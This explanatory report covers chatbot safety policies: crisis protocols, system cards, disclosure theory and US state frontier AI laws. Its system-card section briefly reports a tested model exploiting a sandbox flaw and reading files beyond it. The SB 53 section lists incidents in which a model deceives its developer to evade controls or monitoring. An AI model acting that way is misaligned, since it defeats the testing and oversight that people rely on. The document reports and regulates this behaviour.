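# Published and Filed Safety Policies for Chatbot Providers

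## What a published chatbot safety policy is

A chatbot safety policy is a company's written account of how it assesses, tests for and reduces the risks from its AI. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. Since 2025, legislators in the European Union and a growing number of US states have required companies to write some of these policies and to post them on a public website, send them to an authority, or both.

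The term covers two kinds of document, frontier AI frameworks and crisis protocols. A frontier AI framework addresses catastrophic risk from a large developer's most capable models. The state laws broadly define catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident causes mass death or injury or about a billion dollars in damage. A crisis protocol describes how a chatbot responds when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Some companies also publish a child safety policy, which describes how the chatbot's design prevents harm to minors.

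### A crisis protocol on a company's website

Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, posts a crisis protocol of about 300 words, *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025). It begins by referring to California's rules on companion chatbots, defined as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The company writes that if Pi detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it will acknowledge the user's distress, encourage the user to seek support and give local crisis lines through ThroughLine, a service that maintains a network of helplines. Pi will interrupt conversations that could encourage self-harm, and it may pause a chat so that the user takes a break. The company also says it runs "custom safety benchmarks" on its models and regularly assesses the quality of Pi's responses.

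A reader learns from this that Pi has some way of detecting a crisis, that referral to a helpline is the main response, and that the company tests for the problem. The text omits how Pi detects a crisis, how many it misses, when a pause begins, what score counts as a pass on the benchmarks, and what score Pi got. Outsiders can check a few of the statements, for example by typing a worrying message into Pi and seeing whether a helpline appears, but they cannot check whether the company "regularly assesses" anything.

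Other protocols are even less detailed. CHAI, which runs a companion app for adults, has a protocol of two short paragraphs in its *Safety Center*. CHAI says it scans every user message in real time and either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer response, which is more definite than Inflection AI's wording on detection. The protocol includes no test of how well the scanning works.

The law allows policies to be this brief. California requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts but does not define the term, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out. The think tank's later paper, *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, examines the crisis-protocol laws of nearly a dozen states and finds that none sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

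### Policies, risk assessments, system cards, incident reports and audits

The missing numbers are sometimes in another document. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a longer crisis protocol than Inflection AI's. Anthropic says there that its detection systems also look for users seeking help for someone else and for fiction with significant themes of suicide, and that a banner then points the user to crisis services. The company calls these systems "regularly evaluated" and gives no results, but it links to a December 2025 post that has some. In that post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its test scenarios for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. In a harder test, researchers had the models continue real conversations that users had shared, starting from the middle. An older model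 had handled some of these conversations badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

So the protocol contains the promise and the post contains the finding. A reader with only the protocol could not tell a company at 86% from a company at 56%. The distinction extends to five kinds of document, which people often lump together:

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it, and when |
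|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | What the company will do about a risk | The company, in advance |
| Risk assessment | Which harms the company expects, how likely they are and what reduces them | The company, before launch or at intervals |
| System card | One model's tests, results and safeguards | The developer, at the model's release |
| Incident report | What went wrong and how the company responded | The company, after the event |
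| Independent audit | Whether the company met the law or its own policy | An outside body, after looking at the company's conduct |

Real documents don't fit the table's categories neatly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and includes some material from almost every category. The company's policy on catastrophic risk is a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its risk assessment is also separate, in a periodic report that covers all its models and that each system card updates. The card also describes an incident in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the severity as low. Earlier incidents had already changed the risk assessment. The company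 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing.

The card does not contain an audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model poses little risk of automating AI research. This was an outside test of the model, whereas an auditor would check whether Anthropic had done what its policy commits it to do. The meaning of "audit" varies, so it is worth checking how a given law uses the word. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts any required third-party review of a chatbot system as an independent audit.

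Legislators have given up audit requirements more easily than requirements for written policies, and companies may have resisted audits more. In July 2025, California's chatbot bill, SB 243, still required regular third-party audits with a public summary of the findings, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments then replaced the audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some of its supporters, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

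One weakness of a system card is that the developer chooses the tests, grades them and decides what goes at the top. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that new instructions in its own app had largely dealt with them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says outside researchers thought Anthropic had reported its safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The criticism is fair, but the researchers could make it only because the card included the results. Anthropic's crisis protocol might not have revealed the regressions, because its wording could have stayed the same while the model got worse.

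### Publishing, filing and retaining

The laws also differ in whether a company must publish a document, file it or only retain it. Publishing means putting it on a public website, where users, journalists, researchers, competitors and opposing lawyers can read it. Filing means submitting it to an authority, which may keep it confidential. A company that only has to retain a document keeps it in case an authority asks for it, and outsiders may never see it.

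California uses the first two for crisis protocols. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* requires a company to maintain a protocol and publish details of it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* also requires companies to file annually with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027, and the office must post data from the filings online. The California Department of Public Health says it will review the data for further policy recommendations. No company has yet had to file, so it is not yet known what officials will learn.

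The required disclosure may be less than the bill's sponsors first wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the bill as it stood that April would have required companies to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user. Under the final text, companies instead report how many times they referred a user to crisis services, along with their protocols. That number counts only the times a safeguard worked, so a company would report zero if its chatbot missed every crisis or if its users never had one.

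Published text can also be incomplete. California asks for "details" of the protocol, and Anthropic mentions internal procedures for concerns from users or third parties but does not describe them. Its August 2026 risk report is public in redacted form. A duty to retain matters most when the published text is incomplete. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest developers, a company that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years.

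### Developers and providers

Which company has to write the policy depends on each company's role. A developer trains an AI model, while a chatbot provider, called an operator, supplier or deployer in some laws, offers a chatbot to the public. Anthropic is both, because it trains Claude and runs the Claude.ai app for consumers. It also sells access to Claude through an API, an interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products.

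The same model behaves quite differently through the bare API and on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For the long-conversation tests in its September 2026 card, Anthropic's policy experts described an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 passed 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on Claude.ai. The samples are small (with margins of 14 and 7 percentage points), but the gap is too wide to be noise. On child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. Single-message tests showed little of this difference. On suicide and self-harm, the model gave harmless responses more than 99% of the time in both settings.

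The 60% does not establish a decline from the 86% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 nine months earlier, also without a system prompt. Anthropic revises its tests between releases and warns that even an old model's scores change from card to card.

A company that licenses a model may start closer to the first number. Anthropic encourages customers who build on its API to add comparable safeguards, but leaves the decision to them. Snap, an early example of a licensee, opened its My AI chatbot to all Snapchat users in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the bot ran on OpenAI's technology but had to follow Snapchat's own trust and safety guidelines. A reader could not have learned from OpenAI's documents alone how My AI would treat a distressed teenager.

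Chatbot laws mostly put the duty on the provider. SB 243 applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer reads this to mean that a company building on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude must meet the requirements itself and cannot delegate them to its supplier. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, from another law firm, finds the same tendency across the states. Frontier AI laws instead put the duty on the model's developer. The provider of a small companion app may therefore have to publish a crisis protocol for a model it did not train, while the model's developer has to publish a framework about bioweapons and very little about the app.

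### From voluntary frameworks to law

Frontier AI frameworks came first, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December. In both, the company promises to apply stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 gives an example. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches this threshold, so it treats the model as though it does and applies protections such as real-time filters and security against theft of the model. A higher threshold is a model that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls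 short of this one, partly because of its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Inflection AI, pledged to publish frameworks of this sort. They agreed to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. Nobody could enforce the pledge. In 2025, SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI brought the practice under law, and Anthropic now keeps a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to show how it meets both.

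The other line of law began with deaths that had already happened, whereas the catastrophes in these documents are still hypothetical. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued the companion app Character.AI. They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged his suicide and that the company had failed to offer help or tell his parents when he spoke of killing himself, as The Jordan Times reported. Two Texas families sued the same company over other harms to their children. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death, one of several cases in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). These are allegations, and the evidence on chatbots and suicide is mixed. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said that it had stopped their suicidal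 thoughts for a time. But bereaved parents testified before state legislatures and the US Senate, and legislators acted quickly. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025).

California legislators also passed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. Around the time he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, warning that it could amount to a total ban. He signaled that he would rather build on SB 243's disclosure and protocol requirements. Other states have since passed their own laws. By August 2026, Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and listed sixteen chatbot laws as enacted. Two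 of those, Washington's and Oregon's, do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

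## Why publishing a policy might change what a company does

California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a crisis protocol but lets them decide most of what it contains. Legislators who write such laws expect a company to run a safer product if it has to put its safety measures in writing and show them to others. Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about whether this happens, mostly in relation to food, chemicals and consumer loans.

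### Theories for and against

A regulator can tell a company which equipment to use or what result to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines a third approach, in which the regulator requires the company to study its own hazards and plan for them. US meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets its own limit for each, and writes down how it will monitor the limit and what it will do if a reading exceeds it.

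Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits problems where officials cannot easily measure the harm, and where companies differ too much or change too fast for one prescribed method. AI companies change fast, but whether officials can measure the harm depends on the risk. A regulator can test a crisis protocol by typing a suicidal message into a chatbot and grading the reply, but nobody can measure how well a company prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. The theory therefore supports frontier AI frameworks better than it supports crisis protocols, for which a regulator could set a minimum result. Legislators have mostly ignored this difference. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts almost all Western AI regulation, mandatory or voluntary, in the management-based category.

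Writing a plan can change what a company does even if nobody outside the company reads it. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it keeps the plans confidential and does not require anyone to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If planning were the only goal, a law could require chatbot companies to write a policy without publishing it.

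The argument for publishing comes from research on transparency. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a cycle in which a law makes a company release information, people use it to make different choices, and the company notices and changes what it does. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles County must display a hygiene grade in the window. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, and a restaurant with a C loses business. The cycle stops if diners ignore the grade or the owner never connects it to the lost business.

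Even when disclosure changes behavior, it can fail to achieve its purpose. Shoppers might use nutrition labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which would change sales without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a chatbot company could raise the count of crisis referrals it files in California by showing a helpline more often, while its chatbot's replies stayed as bad as before.

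The best-known critics of this kind of law are the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent and contract fine print, and concluded that mandatory disclosure regularly fails. It works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and act on it, and these conditions are rarely all met. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

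In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue that one harm of mandated disclosure is political, because it is easy to enact and can crowd out rules that would do more. They urged policymakers to work out which problems need a substantive response and what kind would help. California's choice of SB 243 over the stricter AB 1064 looks a little like what they feared, though SB 243 may not have been why AB 1064 failed.

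Their main argument applies only partly to chatbot policies because it concerns standard information meant to help an ordinary person make a decision. A suicidal teenager is not going to compare crisis protocols, and the case for publishing them does not depend on that. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, described two benefits of disclosure in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that do not require consumers to read the document. He argued that having to disclose can prompt a company to examine itself, and that financial disclosure gives investors and the government something to sue over when a company lies.

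### Five routes from a document to a company's conduct

A company that has to describe how its chatbot handles a crisis may have to find out. This could change what the company does if it did not already know, cannot write the description without checking, and fixes the problems it finds. The second condition is the least certain. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether Inflection AI tested Pi before writing its 300 words about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, finds that the prospect of regulatory scrutiny often leads companies to formalize their practices. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the paperwork without changing what it does.

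A duty to fix problems can discourage a company from looking for them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a study will turn up a change worth $1 million to it. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the company does it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company doesn't do the study. A chatbot provider that must fix every failure it finds has a similar reason to run fewer tests, unless the law requires them.

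**Comparison by outsiders.** Parents, schools, journalists and business customers might favor companies with better policies. For this to influence a company, they need policies they can compare and a real choice of products, and the company needs to notice when they leave. The main problem is that the policies are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier AI frameworks take similar approaches but define their risk tiers and thresholds differently and commit to different testing schedules. Crisis protocols often contain no figures to compare.

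Expert readers could compare policies for everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt this, because consumer watchdogs often rely on their own tests instead of company disclosures. This is partly true of chatbots, since a researcher can test Pi without reading the protocol. But the researcher can learn from the protocol what the company promised, and breaking a promise damages a company more than scoring poorly on a test. Companies may also act before anyone makes a comparison. Fung and colleagues note that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out.

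*Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of a later book by Fung, Graham and Weil, raises a more basic objection to relying on comparison. It warns that transparency suits only problems where it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of labeling it and letting drivers choose, because it would not accept that children in some towns would breathe more lead. A legislator who will not accept that some chatbots protect suicidal children less than others should want a minimum standard, whatever companies publish.

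**Staff.** An engineer under pressure to release a model before the tests are finished can point out that the company has publicly promised to test before release. This works only if the engineer knows the rule and sees the breach, and the manager has some reason to listen. Publication helps the engineer know the rule, but a breach may still be hard to see. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that senior managers, directors and employees on other projects may not know whether their own company follows its framework. The manager's reason to listen is less certain, because it depends on the chance that the breach will come out, and so on whether employees can report it safely. Vague wording such as "regularly assess" also gives the engineer very little to point to.

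**Enforcement.** A false-statement rule bans materially misleading claims about risks or about a company's compliance with its own policy, so it can turn a broken promise into a legal violation. But an enforcer has to learn of the breach, and many promises are too vague to be false. Publication can also help the company in court. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that judges may strike down an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller who made the required disclosure can answer that nothing was hidden. A chatbot provider might likewise offer its posted protocol as evidence that it took care.

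A detailed policy from one company can lead others to copy it, because it shows them what is possible and makes it awkward for them to do less. This assumes that the detail is good enough to follow, that weaker companies have the resources to follow it, and that matching the leader benefits them. I expect the wording to spread much faster than the work it describes, because copying text is easy and very few small companies can reproduce the safety benchmarks.

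Companies can also copy each other's weaker standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI developer weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Some frameworks make this easier. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed.

For crisis protocols, comparison by users looks like the least promising of these mechanisms, and copying could help or hurt. Staff and enforcers are more likely to change what a company does, but only if the policy commits the company to something it could fail to do.

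### One promise written three ways

The invented promises below all concern the same test.

| Version | Wording | What would break it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague aim | "We regularly test how our chatbot responds to users at risk of self-harm and work to improve it." | Almost nothing short of never testing | Someone with the company's internal records |
| Procedure | "Before releasing a model in our app, we run 500 simulated long conversations with users at risk of self-harm. Two clinicians grade each one." | Releasing a model without the test, running fewer conversations, or using unqualified graders | An employee, an auditor, or a court that can demand records |
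| Procedure with a pass mark and a consequence | The same, plus: "We release the model only if 95% of conversations pass. We post the score and the conversations on release day." | Any of the above, a missing score, or the release of a model that failed | Anyone, for the last two |

Suppose a journalist finds that a company's chatbot gives a suicidal user terrible advice. If the company's policy states only a vague aim, the company can reply that it is still working to improve. If the policy commits it only to running a test, it can reply that it ran the test. If the policy commits it to publishing the score and keeping any model that scores below a set minimum out of the app, the journalist can look up the score. The company has broken its promise if there is no score, or if the score is below the minimum and the model is in the app anyway.

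The journalist could also rerun the conversations, but would need to interpret the results more cautiously. In a test of 500 conversations, chance can move a score near 95% by about two points either way, so it could explain a result of 93%. It would not plausibly explain a result of 75%, though the journalist's graders might have been stricter.

Most of the third version's advantage comes from the promise to post the score. Without that promise, the company would still have a pass mark, but outsiders could not see whether a model had met it.

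Even the third version would leave room for evasion if it described the test less exactly. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, handled single messages about suicide better than long conversations, and long conversations better on Claude.ai than through the API. A company that promised a 95% pass rate without naming the type of conversation or the product could choose a test it was sure to pass.

So an outsider can check a promise if they can say beforehand what would show that the company had broken it, and can then look for that evidence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces how commitments changed between versions of frontier AI frameworks, uses six criteria that help with this. It counts a change as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. The vague aim has a loose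 scope and a weak obligation, and the other four are missing or nearly so.

### The incentive to promise less

The third version is the most useful to outsiders and the riskiest for the company. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise only if the cost of keeping it, C, is less than p × F, where p is the chance of getting caught breaking it and F is the penalty, including fines, damages and lost customers. This is a simplified version of Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a company carries out a money-losing plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so is larger than the loss.

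A voluntary promise also has to be worth making for the company. Let B be what the company gains from it, such as the goodwill of parents. If the company makes the promise and keeps it, it ends up with B − C. If it makes the promise and breaks it, it can expect B − pF. If both are below zero, it won't make the promise.

Here are three cases with invented numbers, in millions of dollars a year. Keeping the promise costs 2 in every case, and the penalty is 50.

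| B | p | pF | Promise and keep | Promise and break | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 5 | +1 | −2 | Makes the promise and keeps it |
| 3 | 2% | 1 | +1 | +2 | Makes the promise and breaks it |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Never makes the promise |

Better detection turns the second case into the first, which is what legislators hope for. But if the promise earns little goodwill, the third case applies and the company makes no promise.

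A company can also publish a vague aim instead of staying silent. Suppose the vague aim earns half as much goodwill as the strict promise, 1.5 instead of 3, but costs only 0.1 to keep and carries almost no risk of a penalty. This leaves the company with 1.4, compared with 1 from the strict promise in the first case. So even a company that would have done the full testing and kept its word gains more by publishing the vague aim, unless readers reward precision more than this example assumes.

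A law that only requires companies to publish a policy lets them comply with a vague one. Heavier penalties for broken promises could make the wording even vaguer. Even a careful company will sometimes miss a deadline or run 490 conversations instead of the 500 it promised, so its lawyers may decide it is safest not to publish any numbers.

The model leaves out a lot, including other reasons to test well. Many people who build chatbots want them to be safe, and a company that fears a lawsuit over a death may test thoroughly whatever its policy says. A vague policy is therefore weak evidence of poor testing. However, Zhu found that 75% of the changes traced in frontier AI frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. That fits the drift the model predicts but doesn't prove the model right, because a company might also drop a commitment after learning that the test it required was useless.

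### Ways to counter the incentive

The most direct answer is for the law to set minimum content, either in general terms or in detail. Massachusetts requires chemical users to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, and Coglianese and Lazer doubt that an inspector could say what that means. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents instead lists eight things that operating instructions must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Too much detail would take away the flexibility that justified regulating through plans.

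The rule for meat plants suggests a compromise in which a chatbot law would require each provider to name its test, its pass mark and what happens after a failure, but let the provider choose the numbers. A provider could set a low pass mark, but it would have to publish it and risk embarrassment.

Companies will try to influence what the minimum contains. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, another chapter by Fung, Graham and Weil, explains why they often succeed. A few companies bear the cost of disclosure, while the benefits are spread thinly over a large public. Legislators tend to rush through compromise disclosure laws after a crisis and then lose interest. The laws improve when organized users keep up the pressure or when some companies find that stricter rules help them against competitors. Chatbot laws also followed a crisis, and the bereaved parents who campaigned for them may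 prove an unusually determined group of users.

A common standard would go further, because every provider would take the same test. Similarly, the US Department of Agriculture sets limits for E. coli and Salmonella in meat on top of each plant's own plan. A common test would make providers much easier to compare, but it would also give companies a reason to tune their chatbots to it, and regulators would have to keep replacing it as the products changed.

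Audits raise p for conduct that outsiders cannot see. They would help most with the second version of the promise, the bare procedure, because an auditor can ask for the records. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is any good. A company with a vague enough policy should easily pass a compliance review, so audits without minimum content requirements for policies give companies another reason to be vague.

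The quality of the audit matters too. In the most minimal audit Homewood and colleagues describe, a big accounting firm reviews sources such as public documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. That would hardly change p. A deeper review costs more and exposes secrets. In one case they cite, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data. Coglianese and Lazer add that auditors who depend on the company for business have a reason to be lenient.

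Companies also hold back because they fear getting stuck with a promise that turns out to be a mistake. A law can ease that fear by letting them change the policy if they explain why. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that readers may learn from a justification why a policy changed but not what changed. By Zhu's strict standard, companies' own accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a policy and 52% of those that strengthened one.

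Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list each change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu checked all 61 commitments for one revision. Five had changed materially, and the marked-up copy showed all of them. The company's summaries omitted or only partly described two of the five.

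## State laws on safety frameworks for the largest AI developers

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, even if no one is harmed and the company never lies about it. New York and Illinois have since enacted close copies of it. All three states let developers decide what to promise, so developers still have an incentive to promise little. Only Illinois will require an outsider to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

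### Which companies SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

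Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and the results of their risk assessments. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) imposes fines only on large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would not be fined under that section.

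The law does not cover a chatbot provider that licenses its model from another developer, because the provider has not trained a model. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that fine-tunes another developer's openly available model, because the computing total includes the original training run.

### What the framework must describe

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

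1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in light of the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
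6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new disclosure
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all of this out
10. managing the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

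The second and third subjects come closest to requiring a test, a pass mark and a consequence, but the developer picks the threshold, the test and the safeguard, and SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them. In its bill analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably cover the fifth subject by writing that it consults outside experts when appropriate.

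The company must review the framework at least once a year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. The statute does not specify which version binds the company between the change and its publication. For example, a company could drop a promise on March 1, release a model on March 10 that would have broken it, and publish the change on March 31.

### What the public sees and what the state sees

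A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer's report includes the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report also includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can contain all of this, so a company that already publishes one may need to add only a few details.

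In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to outsiders for use, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a report on it. Instead, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and outsiders cannot get the summaries through a public records request. Because the duty covers only assessments the company has made, the office depends on the company to look for problems.

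All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
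- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

These reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

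### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if the developer fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework.

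Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, but gives them only two. The company violates SB 53 by releasing the model, and the attorney general does not need to show that the shorter test missed anything. If the company then writes in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it may also violate the false-statement rule.

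The false-statement rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore still be in breach, though the mistake might lower the penalty. This gives lawyers another reason to prefer loose wording.

The fine is small for a company of this size. If a developer has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000. A company at the revenue threshold takes in nearly $10 million a week, so skipping two weeks of testing could easily be worth more than the expected fine. The total could rise if a court counted each missed test as a separate violation, but the penalty section has no rule for counting violations. Embarrassment, lost customers and worried staff probably deter large developers more than the fine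 does, and a finding that a company broke the law could make all three worse.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since the affected developers will operate in these states and nationwide.

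| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same, with an exemption for academic research at accredited colleges | Same as California |
| Documents | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Same as New York, but with a yearly statement and an audit report |
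| Recipient of filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives incident and audit reports |
| Public | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Confidential | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Same | Same |
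| Deadline for publishing framework changes | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
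| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

The penalties in the table are for breaches of the main duties. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of administering the law, and can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership statement. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and only the attorney general can sue over it.

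New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to file their frameworks. New York therefore seems the best placed of the three states to demand more precise frameworks without passing a new law.

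New York's law gives employees weaker protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, including a failure to follow the framework. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

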